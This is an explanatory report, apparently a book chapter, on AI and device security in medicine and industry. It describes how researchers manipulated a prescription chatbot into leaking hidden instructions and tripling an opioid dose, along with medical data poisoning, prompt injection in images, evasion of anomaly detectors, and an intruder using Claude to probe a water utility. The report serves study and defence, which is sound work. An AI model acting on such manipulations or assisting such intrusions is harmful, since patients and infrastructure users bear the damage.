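The experiment also assumed that the attacker could already alter the patient's messages, for instance through a malicious browser extension. The 94.4 percent is therefore the success rate after a break-in, and nobody knows how common such break-ins are. The models were general-purpose products without a clinic's safeguards or a supervising clinician, and later updates may have changed how they respond. Still, the difference between 102 and four is far too large to be due to chance.

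False information can mislead a model without any break-in. Medical Economics (2025) reports that in simulated cases at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, models repeated or elaborated on planted medical falsehoods up to 83 percent of the time. A cautionary instruction reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. Science-Based Medicine describes a larger test of 20 models, in which models were more likely to accept a falsehood written in a physician's voice.

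### Utah's prescription-renewal service

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system handle routine prescription renewals. A patient confirms their identity online and answers a chatbot's questions about their medical history, and the service checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then renews the prescription or transfers the patient to a Doctronic doctor (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). The pilot covers about 190 drugs and excludes controlled substances and injections. The system can't start a new prescription or change a dose.

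The security company Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot that month. Its researchers got the chatbot to reveal some of its hidden instructions, including the date its medical knowledge ended, and then gave it fake regulatory news from after that date. The chatbot then tripled the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin and classified methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). It also accepted a false claim that regulators had suspended COVID-19 vaccines.

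Mindgard says it contacted Doctronic on 23 January and received an automated message two days later that the issue was resolved. Mindgard replied on 27 January that the flaws remained, and Doctronic's support desk closed the ticket again.

Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle answered that Mindgard had tested the wrong system. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026), he said that the Utah version takes its list of medicines from the patient's records, checks doses against outside databases and can renew only what a doctor has already prescribed. A researcher might get the chatbot to promise a drug that isn't on the list, he said, but that would not produce a prescription. Mindgard's founder replied that his company could not prove or disprove that a separate version existed.

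Pavelle's answer is convincing about OxyContin, if the system works as he describes, because a list stored outside the model doesn't change when somebody misleads the model. But the list can't detect everything that makes a renewal unsafe. If a patient has become pregnant since the last prescription and the chatbot's summary leaves this out, both checks still pass, because the drug is on the list and the dose matches the old one.

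Most of Mindgard's manipulations also ended with the session, which limits the danger to other patients. The exception was the clinical note the chatbot writes for a doctor. SC Media reports that the researchers got a false dose into such a note, which could then go to a clinician for approval.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* acknowledges the test and concludes that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users. After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is only weak evidence that the AI is safe, because a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request.

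### What a reviewing doctor can catch

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had begun, and in April called on the state to suspend it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician reviews every refill in the first phase. The physician therefore supervises the system, as a driver supervises a car with driver assistance.

Results from the first five months look good. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the cases where the first had asked for more information. At least one physician found renewal appropriate in 97 percent of the cases where the AI had recommended it.

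The 97 percent figure is generous. The second physician saw only cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small.

A more serious limitation is that the physicians judged each renewal by the information the AI had gathered. Their agreement is evidence that the AI draws reasonable conclusions from its own notes, but doesn't show that the notes are right. The same limitation applies to the claim, on a slide from the State of Utah, that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other.

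Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 dangerous errors leave a visible sign in the AI's summary, such as an impossible dose, and the other 80 are missing facts. A doctor who spots 90% of the visible signs catches 18 errors. A second, equally careful doctor reading the same summary raises the total to about 20, and further doctors add almost nothing. If the first doctor instead phones the patient and uncovers half of the missing facts, the total rises to 58.

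Doctors with access to the original evidence can still be misled if they see a wrong AI assessment first. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside a supposed AI assessment, which the researchers had made wrong in some cases. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and only about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82 to about 46 percent.

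A clinician is therefore an effective fallback only if they have a separate source of information and enough time to use it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether renewals should depend on access to one such source, the patient's record from an in-person provider, and the state's slides list improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot. The record would help more with an old diagnosis that the patient forgot to mention than with a symptom that began last week.

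The pilot also reduces review over time, and in the second phase Doctronic will check only 10 percent of cases. If a flaw affects *k* patients, the chance that a random 10 percent sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9^*k*, so the flaw has to affect 22 patients before that chance reaches 90 percent. Sampling can find a recurring error, but it gives individual patients little protection because nine in ten cases go unchecked.

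There is a case for accepting this, since the physicians judged 31 percent of the AI's referrals to a doctor overly cautious, and full review of every simple renewal uses time that sicker patients need. Utah has since gone further. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a service from Nolla Health began writing first prescriptions for acne there in October 2026. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 afterwards, followed by monthly spot checks. The service covers only creams and gels, for which a late correction is usually good enough, but such a correction would be much less useful for a heart medicine.

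FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the state has also added independent evaluators. The evaluators could give the reviewing doctors some cases with deliberate omissions and count how many the doctors catch. This would test the fallback much better than agreement rates do.

### The Contec patient monitors

Patient monitors in hospitals and homes can mislead clinicians before any AI model is involved. The Contec CMS8000 is a conventional monitor, made in China, that displays vital signs such as heart rate. On 30 January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* that an unauthorised person could control it remotely. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a warning alongside the FDA's.

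CISA's *ICS Medical Advisory* lists three weaknesses and rates their severity at 9.3 out of 10. An attacker could run code on the monitor by sending it specially formatted network messages. The monitor also contacted a fixed internet address, bypassing the hospital's network settings, and could accept files from it. Finally, it sent out patient data.

An attacker who controlled the monitor could make a failing heart look normal or a healthy one appear to be failing. A nearby nurse might notice that the display did not match the patient's condition. CISA adds that an attacker could exploit every vulnerable monitor on a shared network at once, so comparing monitors would not necessarily reveal the problem.

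CISA called the connection to the fixed address a backdoor, a hidden way into the device. It thought the feature was unlikely to be an ordinary update mechanism because it lacked the usual checks on the files it received. Team82, the research group of the security company Claroty, examined the same software and concluded that the connection was more likely an insecure design, according to SC Media's *Backdoor in Contec CMS8000 monitors may allow faulty patient readings*. Team82 found the address in the product's manuals, which told hospitals to assign it to a central monitoring computer on their own network.

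The manuals are good evidence against a secret plan, since a spy would have little reason to print the address in them. Missing security checks are common in badly designed products, so they are weak evidence of intent. Patients face the same danger whether or not the flaw was deliberate, but intent matters more to a hospital deciding whether to trust the manufacturer's other products or its repair. The FDA's page now mentions a patch, and The Record's *FDA, CISA warn of backdoor in popular patient monitor* reports that the agency knew of no related cybersecurity incidents, injuries or deaths at the time of the warning.

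Before the patch, the FDA advised users to disconnect the monitor from the network and use it only locally, or to stop using it if they depended on remote monitoring. That works on a ward with nurses, but it leaves a patient at home without remote monitoring.

### How a false reading changes an insulin dose

A closed-loop insulin system acts on glucose readings without a clinician reviewing them first. Its sensor typically measures glucose every five minutes, and its controller adjusts the pump based on predicted glucose levels.

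A simplified version of the calculation is

dose = (*G* − *T*)/*S* − *I*.

*G* is the measured glucose, *T* the target, *S* how much one unit of insulin lowers glucose, and *I* the extra insulin still active from earlier doses. Real controllers are more complicated and spread the dose over time.

Suppose the patient's glucose is at its target of 120 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) and one unit of insulin lowers it by 50, but the sensor is stuck at 300. The formula gives 3.6 units, enough to lower glucose by 180, which is more than the patient has. The body would resist the fall, but the patient could still have a seizure or die.

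The false reading also disables the feedback that normally corrects such mistakes. True glucose falls after a dose, while the reading stays at 300. Because the controller subtracts *I*, it doesn't give another full dose five minutes later, but it does replace the first dose as the insulin wears off.

A cap on active insulin limits the damage, at a price.

| Cap on extra active insulin | Glucose after the dose if 300 was false and the true level was 120 | Glucose after the dose if 300 was true |
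|---|---|---|
| None | Life-threateningly low | 120 |
| 2 units | About 20, life-threatening | 200 |
| 1 unit | 70, the usual threshold for low glucose | 250 |
| 0.5 units | 95 | 275 |

Glucose stays above a safe floor *L* only if the extra insulin dose is at most (*G* − *L*)/*S*, where *G* is the true glucose level and *S* is the drop in glucose per unit of insulin. When the sensor is wrong, *G* is unknown, so the designer has to assume a low value. The resulting strict cap leaves the patient with high glucose for longer after a large meal. Some delay in correcting high glucose is reasonable because it usually does its harm over hours or years, while low glucose can kill the same night.

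A controller can also flag glucose readings as suspect when they don't fall after a dose of insulin. But a blocked pump tube produces the same pattern and requires the opposite response, because the patient does need insulin. A finger-prick test can distinguish the two cases if the patient is awake to do it.

False low readings can also kill, though more slowly, by making the controller withhold insulin. In November 2025 the sensor maker Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors were reading too low. The cause was a production fault, not an attack. Abbott had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide potentially linked to the problem.

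Deliberate interference with pumps has so far only been shown to be possible. In 2019 Medtronic recalled older MiniMed pumps, also conventional devices, because someone nearby could connect to them wirelessly and change their settings. The FDA knew of no patients harmed this way. The recall shows that a dose limit has to be in the pump, where wireless commands can't change it, because an attacker who can send commands straight to the pump can bypass a limit in a phone app.

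### Tampered scans

A radiologist who reads scans remotely relies on the image file being accurate. In 2019 Mirsky, Mahler, Shelef and Elovici showed that software could add a convincing lung tumour to a CT scan or remove a real one. With a hospital's permission, they also hid a small computer in its radiology network and intercepted scans, which the hospital was sending unencrypted.

Three radiologists who did not know the scans had been altered diagnosed cancer in 99 percent of those with a fake tumour and missed it in 94 percent of those with a real tumour removed. After learning about the manipulation, they read 20 more scans and still misdiagnosed 60 percent of those with fake tumours and 87 percent of those with tumours removed. A model trained to detect lung cancer did no better.

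Three radiologists are a small group, and the percentages could differ with others. But the result from the second round is hard to dismiss, because even readers who expected manipulation often could not see it. A second remote opinion on the same file would not have helped much. A digital signature that the scanner adds to each image would help by making any later change detectable, though it would not protect against an intruder in the scanner itself.

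*Back-in-Time Diffusion* (Grabovski and colleagues, 2024) later reported better automatic detection of added and removed tumours. Another later paper, *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, describes an attack that hides instructions for a vision-language model in an image or its accompanying data, without altering the anatomy shown. Its preprint reports tests of four leading models from 2024, in which an attacker needed only to interact with the model.

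### Poisoned medical text

An attacker can also corrupt a medical model before any patient uses it. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025). They replaced a small part of a standard text collection with medical misinformation written by another model, then trained language models from scratch on the altered collection.

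In one experiment, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.001 percent, with text from false articles that cost about five dollars to generate. Harmful content in the model's answers rose by 4.8 percent.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a hospital comparing products by their scores would not have noticed the poisoning. Alber and colleagues found a useful defence, which checks a model's statements against a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content with an F1 score of 85.7 percent, and together these figures imply that about one in five alarms was false.

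The experiment is good evidence that tiny amounts of bad text can affect a model, but weaker evidence of how much harm the same attack would do to a commercial chatbot. The models tested had at most four billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial ones, and large developers filter their data and train their models further. The experiment also assumed that the attacker could get the false articles into the training data.

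An attacker who can edit a trained model can insert false information without poisoning its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1 percent of a model's weights planted chosen false facts while the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks. This attack requires access to the model's files, which a hospital can restrict more easily than a developer can check the internet for poisoned training data.

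### Surgery over a network

In remote surgery, a surgeon at a console moves a robot's instruments and watches them on video. The systems described here are conventional rather than autonomous, since the surgeon controls every movement. Commands take time to reach the robot, and the video takes time to come back. If this round trip takes 0.3 seconds, an instrument moving at 20 mm per second travels 6 mm before the surgeon sees the effect of a command, which can be enough to cut a blood vessel instead of only touching it.

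Surgeons operating remotely can compensate for delay by slowing down, but only up to a point. In simulator experiments that Xu and colleagues published in 2014, delays of up to 0.2 seconds had little effect, while delays of 0.8 seconds or more made surgery inadvisable. A varying delay is probably worse than a steady one because the surgeon can't learn to allow for it.

When the connection drops, a surgical robot can freeze, much as a driverless car can stop in its lane. In both cases, whether stopping is safe depends on what is happening nearby. A frozen arm is harmless between two steps of an operation, but not if the patient has started to bleed.

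In 2015, Bonaci and colleagues tested attacks on the Raven II, a research robot, at the University of Washington. While an operator used the robot to move rubber blocks on a board, the researchers delayed, dropped and altered commands on their way to it. They could take complete control of the robot. They could also stop it repeatedly by sending commands abrupt enough to trigger its safety software. In 2016, Alemzadeh and colleagues attacked the same type of robot from inside its control computer. They also built a monitor that calculated the physical effect of each command before the robot carried it out and detected harmful commands with about 90 percent accuracy.

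Both experiments used a research machine and involved no patients. Encryption and authentication would block many of the network attacks in the first experiment, but not the attack in the second, because the intruder has already got past them.

Current remote operations on patients rely on a simpler protection, a surgical team beside the patient who can take over if the connection fails. Such a team was ready to finish the operation in June 2025, when Vipul Patel, a surgeon in Orlando, Florida, removed the prostate of a patient in Angola in an FDA-approved trial. This is a much stronger fallback than a doctor reading a chatbot's summary, because the team can see the patient directly and operate without the network.

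The need for this fallback also limits what remote surgery can offer, because the places that would gain most have no surgeon to provide it. Successful trials can't yet justify leaving it out. By the rule used earlier for crash-free miles, even 100 operations without a lost connection would be compatible with the connection failing in 3 percent of cases.

### Surgical navigation and the limits of incident reports

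AI has been blamed for some surgical injuries that involved no attack. The TruDi Navigation System shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that the software would use machine learning. A Reuters investigation, republished in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), compared reports the FDA received before and after the change.

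In the three years or so before AI was added to the surgical navigation system, there were seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards there were at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports allege that the system misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments. One describes a punctured skull base, and two describe strokes after damage to a major artery.

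The number of reports per year rose about ninefold, but the reports don't include the number of operations. If surgeons also used the system nine times as often, the number of reports per operation would not have changed. Publicity and lawsuits can encourage reporting, several reports may describe the same event, and many events are never reported. The FDA says the reports can't be used alone to assign blame.

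Even a proven rise in injuries would not show which part of the system failed. According to Acclarent, the machine learning identifies anatomy and calculates a path between two points that the surgeon chooses. A navigation system also has to track the instruments and align them with the patient's scan, and an error in either step could show an instrument in the wrong place on the screen even if the machine learning worked correctly.

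Both patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed. One plaintiff claims that Acclarent set a goal of only 80 percent accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence of a causal connection. Reuters could not verify the claims. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two cases are weaker evidence about the device than cases from unrelated hospitals would be.

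Reuters counted at least 1,401 FDA reports between 2021 and October 2025 on devices that the agency lists as using AI, but only 115 mention software, algorithms or programming. A separate review linked 60 such devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43 percent came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. An early recall suggests that testing before sale missed a problem, though it can also mean that the manufacturer was monitoring the device closely.

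Investigators would need the software version, the instrument positions the system recorded and the patient's scan to find the cause of a TruDi injury, because they would have to compare what the screen displayed with where the instrument was. They would also need the number of operations performed with each version to determine whether the AI made surgery more dangerous.

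## Industrial manufacturing and its shutdown systems

Operators in a chemical plant rarely see the process they run because it takes place inside closed pipes and vessels, so they depend on instruments as much as a remote doctor does. But a well-designed plant also has a separate control system used only to stop the process when it becomes dangerous, and few remote patients have a similar protection.

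### How a plant is controlled

Sensors measure temperature, pressure and flow. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer, reads the sensors many times a second and sets the valves and motors. Operators watch the readings on screens and adjust the target values. Engineers call this equipment operational technology, to distinguish it from office computers.

The safety instrumented system works alongside the ordinary controller, ideally with its own sensors, logic and valves. Suppose a reactor normally runs at 8 bar. The ordinary controller keeps it at that pressure, an alarm sounds at 10 bar, and the safety system cuts off the feed at 12 bar. A mechanical relief valve opens at 15 bar, even if every computer in the plant has failed.

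A safety system acts only when something goes wrong, so it can be broken for months before anyone notices. If dangerous hidden faults occur λ times a year and technicians test the system every *T* years, the chance that it is broken when needed is about λ*T*/2. With λ = 0.02 and a yearly test, that chance is 1 percent. If the system has to act once every ten years, it will fail to prevent an accident about once every 1,000 years.

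Adding a duplicate system lowers the chance of failure to about (λ*T)²/3, or 0.013 percent, if the two fail independently. If 5 percent of faults instead disable both, perhaps because one technician miscalibrated both sensors, the chance is about 0.06 percent, and shared faults account for roughly four-fifths of it.

These figures cover only chance failures. An attacker could disable the safety system first and then cause the emergency.

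### Where AI enters

| Use of AI | What the model does | A dangerous mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Fault prediction | Estimates from vibration or temperature when a machine will fail | Misses a bearing that is about to break |
| Quality inspection | Looks for defects in pictures of finished parts | Passes a cracked brake part, which fails in somebody's car |
| Process optimisation | Recommends or sets temperatures, speeds and flows | Moves the process close to a limit it was not trained on |
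| Robot guidance | Finds parts and people in camera images | Takes a worker for a part |

Plants typically use predictive models near the machines and language models in the business network, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US agency CISA wrote with Australian and other partners. Some newer programmable logic controllers (PLCs) also run small trained models themselves.

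The risk a model poses depends more on what it can do without human approval than on where it is located. An engineer can reject a bad maintenance forecast, but a model that directly sets a valve changes the process before anyone has checked its output.

### Stuxnet and Triton

Stuxnet was one of two attacks on conventional systems that shaped how engineers think about plant security. This malicious software, discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed their speed and falsified the sensor readings, so operators saw a normal process. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, estimated that it might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

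Operators learned from Stuxnet that a screen isn't independent evidence of what a machine is doing. Ten screens that take their data from one compromised controller will all show the same false reading. A gauge connected directly to the machine, or a technician who hears that the machine sounds wrong, can reveal the error.

Attackers still falsify operators' displays. *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File* (Eurasia Review, 2026), an opinion piece, describes an April 2026 US advisory about Iranian-affiliated attackers who did this and disrupted operations. The advisory documented financial losses but no catastrophic physical failure.

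The Triton malware went further because it reached the safety system. In 2017 attackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, and the controllers shut the plant down in June and again in August. Investigators took the first shutdown for an ordinary fault and found the malware only after the second. The security company FireEye reported that the controllers stopped the plant when their redundant processors failed a check for matching programs.

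Nobody was hurt in the attack, and the attackers probably didn't intend the shutdowns that exposed them. In 2022 US prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian government research institute over the attack and alleged that it was meant to enable physical damage.

The redundancy check worked, but the plant was also lucky. Its safety controllers were reachable over a network, and a physical switch that should have blocked changes to their programs was in the wrong position. Disabling a safety system doesn't injure anyone unless the process also becomes dangerous, but attackers who control the process as well can make it dangerous. This is a strong reason to keep at least one protection that doesn't use software, such as a relief valve.

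### Learned anomaly detectors

Since operators can't always recognise false readings, plants can train a model to detect them. A common design learns from normal operation to compress all the sensor readings into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. It reconstructs combinations of readings well only if they're familiar, so if a pump is filling a closed tank but the reported level isn't rising, the reconstruction will probably be poor.

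For *n* sensors with readings *x*ᵢ and reconstructions *x̂*ᵢ, the detector calculates the average squared error,

*E* = (1/*n*) Σ (*x̂*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)²,

and raises an alarm when *E* exceeds a threshold.

In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019), Erba, Taormina and colleagues tested ways to evade these detectors. Replaying old, normal readings, roughly as Stuxnet did, worked badly unless the attacker controlled at least 95 percent of the readings. With less control, the old values didn't fit the current ones and caused more alarms.

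The researchers then altered only a few readings, choosing values consistent with the rest. Suppose a detector monitors 82 sensors and raises an alarm when *E* exceeds 0.03. If four sensors each have an error of 1 and the others have none, *E* is 4/82, or about 0.05, and the alarm sounds. Halving those four errors reduces *E* to about 0.012, so there is no alarm.

On data from WADI, a water-distribution test bed, the detector flagged 68% of abnormal moments. Altering four of the 82 sensors to conceal the anomalies cut that share, known as recall, to 12%.

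At a recall of 0.12, the misses are unlikely to be independent, because the same concealment continues from one reading to the next. If they were independent, that recall could still be useful, since an attack lasting 20 readings would escape every alarm only about 8 percent of the time. With continuing concealment, the attack could stay hidden for much longer.

Erba and colleagues also carried out their attacks in real time on a physical test bed. One version required no knowledge of the detector's internal workings and worked against detectors with other neural-network designs. But the attacker still needed access to the plant's network, and newer detectors may resist these attacks better.

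An attack is much harder to hide if each sensor authenticates its readings, but many plants have decades-old devices that can't do this. A detector is still useful against ordinary faults and careless attackers, but it shouldn't be the only thing that can stop the process. The same applies to the running-sum detector used against slow drift in a car's position.

### What CISA and its partners advise

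The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary. Its firmest recommendation is that "AI such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". One reason they give is that LLMs are unreliable and tend to invent plausible but false information.

This allows a language model to summarise maintenance records. The boundary is less clear in practice, because an operator may ask the model whether a valve is safe to open and act on the answer, which delegates a safety decision to the model.

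The agencies also want plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, but they acknowledge that problems can escalate before operators notice. A person has time to review a change to a tank that takes 40 minutes to fill, but not a change that could burst a pipe in five seconds. For AI that changes control logic directly, the agencies therefore recommend safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors that prompt a human to intervene.

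Too many prompts can leave operators investigating mostly false alarms. For example, a detector that checks the plant once a minute and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1 percent of checks will produce more than 500 false alarms a year. If the plant suffers one attack in that time, almost every alarm an operator investigates will be false. The agencies therefore tell plants to compare the number of false alarms with how often real problems occur.

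They also recommend that any process using AI be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and that the plant decide in advance how poorly the model must perform before the process switches. The plant must therefore keep the old controls working, which reduces the savings from automation. Buyers should ask whether they can turn AI features off and whether the equipment works without a constant connection to the vendor. Where possible, the plant should send data out to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the control network.

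### The attack on Polish plants

On 29 December 2025, less than four weeks after the guidance came out, attackers stopped the controllers at a Polish heat and power plant serving about 50,000 residents, shutting down a steam turbine and the water-treatment system. The operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, according to *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team. They began at about 7:30 a.m., half an hour after the attack, while the attackers were still in the network. No customers lost heat or electricity.

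As with Triton, the company first suspected an ordinary cause. Because contractors were doing maintenance, it assumed they had made a mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of similar events. Resetting the controllers shortened the outage but erased their logs, and the analysis took more than three months.

The attack was part of a wider campaign. At least 30 wind and solar farms lost contact with grid operators but kept generating electricity, according to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026). The attackers also tried to destroy data at a manufacturer and at a larger plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, where security software blocked them. CERT Polska linked the campaign to a group associated with Russia's security service, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security companies ESET and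 Dragos attributed it to a different group.

AI played at most a small part in the attacks. CERT Polska concluded from the coding style and some nonsensical comments that a language model had probably written one function in the program used against the manufacturer. The function seemed meant to destroy files faster than overwriting them completely would, but it was much slower. The analysis of the smaller heating plant mentions no AI.

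A later attack in Israel did more physical damage. In May 2026, it broke freezer compressors and spoiled food at a large food plant, stopping production for more than a week (KJZZ, *A new cold war*, 2026). In October, attackers disrupted refrigeration at several French supermarket chains. Temperatures reportedly reached 50°C in places and fires broke out (Mathur, *From supermarkets to airports*, 2026). A cooling system failure can evidently endanger people as well as food.

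The clearest evidence of AI helping an attacker comes from a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. In January 2026, an unknown intruder used Anthropic's Claude to explore the utility's office network. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* (2026) reports that Claude identified a gateway to the industrial systems as a valuable target, although the intruder had shown no earlier interest in such systems. Claude's attempts to log in failed, and Dragos found no evidence that anyone had entered the control network.

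Dragos concluded that the AI had added speed but no new industrial techniques, even though the company sells industrial security and benefits when utilities worry about such attacks. The added speed is still a problem for a plant that relies on intruders not understanding what they have found. In all these incidents, AI was at most a tool for the attackers, none of whom attacked a plant by misleading its AI.

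### Robots beside people

Most industrial robots work in fenced or otherwise guarded cells. International safety standards limit a robot to 0.25 metres per second in manual reduced-speed mode, which workers use to program it from inside the guarded area. Collaborative robots can work without a fence if they limit their force, or if they slow down and stop as people approach.

For the second method, the robot must start stopping while the person is still at least

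*d* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *b*

away. Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed, *v*ᵣ the robot's speed, *t*ᵣ the system's reaction time, *t*ₛ the stopping time and *b* the braking distance. Designers add a margin for measurement errors and for an outstretched arm. The table assumes a person walking at 1.6 m/s and a robot that brakes at 2.5 m/s².

| Robot speed | Reaction time | Minimum distance, before margins |
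|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.36 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.1 s | 1.10 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.4 s | 1.88 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.1 s | 2.44 m |

A camera model that takes an extra 0.3 seconds to process an image therefore adds nearly 80 centimetres to the required distance. The formula also works only if the sensor detects the person at all. A laser scanner responds to any sufficiently large object, but a trained model has to recognise a person who may be crouching behind a pallet. A sensible design could let the model slow the robot early and leave the final stop to the scanner.

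The robot could also stop when the model's confidence is low. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2022), from Germany's Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, describes such a design, in which the arm moves to a safe state and a human then checks the situation. But a model can assign high confidence to a wrong output in unfamiliar situations, where the stop is most needed.

An emergency-stop button helps only if somebody notices the danger and can reach the button. It should work without the robot's main software, so that a fault or an intruder in that software can't disable it.

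Injury records don't isolate the effect of AI. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot-related accidents in US severe-injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, and mobile robots caused 27, mainly leg and foot fractures. The reports omit minor injuries and the hours people worked near robots, so they can't be used to calculate an accident rate.

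Layne (2023) counted 41 robot-related deaths in the US from 1992 to 2017, many of them during maintenance. Maintenance is dangerous partly because the worker is inside the guarded area. In November 2023 a robot in South Korea crushed a man who was inspecting its sensor, reportedly after misidentifying him as a box of vegetables.

Walking robots have shorter injury records but have already shown serious security weaknesses. In September 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, including its G1 and H1 humanoids. The flaw let someone nearby take full control of a robot wirelessly, and a compromised robot could infect others within range. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems and would distribute updates. The robot-security company Alias Robotics separately reported that a G1 sent data about itself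 to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its user.

These were findings by researchers, not attacks that injured people. Still, a flaw that spreads between robots could affect every machine in a warehouse at once, with little warning for the people working beside them.

### When stopping is dangerous

Pressing the stop button is usually the right response when a conveyor belt malfunctions. It may not be enough for processes with energy or weight that remains after the power is cut.

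| Process | What can happen if all power is cut | A better response |
|---|---|---|
| Arm holding a heavy part by suction | The part falls | Brake the arm, maintain the suction and lower the part |
| Furnace | Cooling stops while the furnace is still hot | Cut the fuel but keep the cooling running |
| Reaction that gives off heat | Cooling and stirring stop while the chemicals keep reacting | Stop the feed, keep cooling and stirring |
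| Walking robot | It falls | Crouch or sit, then cut the power |

Some grippers use springs to hold a part without power, which keeps the load from falling. However, a worker whose hand is caught in the gripper needs it to open. The right response can therefore change while a robot is doing the same job.

When a furnace shuts down, the fuel has to stop while the cooling continues. In a glass furnace, the glass can also solidify inside and wreck the equipment. Operators may therefore hesitate to shut it down, so designers should provide a partial shutdown that protects people without destroying the furnace.

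In a chemical reactor, the danger depends on how much unreacted material is already inside. Suppose the temperature is *T* and a full batch would heat itself by Δ*T* if nothing cooled it. If a share *a* of the batch hasn't reacted when cooling fails, the temperature can rise to

*T*ₘₐₓ = *T* + *a*Δ*T*.

With *T* = 80°C and Δ*T* = 150°C, a reactor peaks at 110°C if 20 percent of its batch is unreacted, and at 170°C if 60 percent is. If the mixture starts to decompose violently at 140°C, the plant must keep *a* from exceeding 40 percent, because above that level even stopping the feed immediately may be too late. An optimisation model that adds ingredients faster to increase output could cross this limit while the measured temperature still looks normal.

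Industrial processes can kill people without any AI or attacker being involved. In 2007 a runaway reaction killed four people at T2 Laboratories in Florida. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the cooling system had failed and had no backup.

A walking robot needs power to balance, so it falls if the power is cut while it is standing. If a rigid robot 1.3 metres tall topples from upright, the top of its head hits the floor at √(3*gL*), where *g* is gravitational acceleration and *L* is the robot's height, or about 6 metres per second. A real robot's joints would fold, so this is only a rough guide, but a 35-kilogram machine could badly hurt someone beside it. When the software works, the robot can avoid most of this danger by crouching before the power is cut. If an intruder controls the software, the robot may not crouch, and it is then better to cut the power immediately and let it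 fall. The robot therefore needs both a stop that makes it crouch first and one that cuts the power immediately, as well as enough clear space around it to fall.

Engineers therefore have to choose the safe state for each process, and sometimes for each stage of it. They also have to protect whatever that state depends on. If a reactor is safe only while cooling water flows, the pumps need a power supply and controls that an attack on the reactor's controller can't disable. Otherwise, an attacker could cause an accident by triggering a shutdown that stops the pumps.

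### Keeping manual skills

Returning to manual control works only if operators still know how to run the process. Bainbridge described in 1983 how operators lose skills they rarely use, and CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI can have the same effect. If a highly automated plant needs one manual start a year and five crews share the shifts, each crew performs one about every five years.

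The Polish operators restored their plant quickly because they had backups and could act without waiting for outside investigators. A plant can preserve its crews' ability to act without outside help by scheduling manual runs and having crews compare the AI's output with other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine. Manual runs may reduce production, so much of the practice will be in simulators. Those exercises should include contradictory readings and false displays, which Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX left out.

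## Building security in from the start

Security by design means deciding what a system must withstand early enough that its designers can still change its sensors, computers and wiring. A plant manager can add a manual-control exercise to next month's schedule, but adding an independent temperature sensor to an existing reactor is harder, because technicians may have to stop the process, empty the vessel and cut a new opening in it.

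The argument for building security in from the start is that early choices of hardware and network layout are costly to change, patches can't add missing hardware, and an attacker needs only one path that the designers overlooked.

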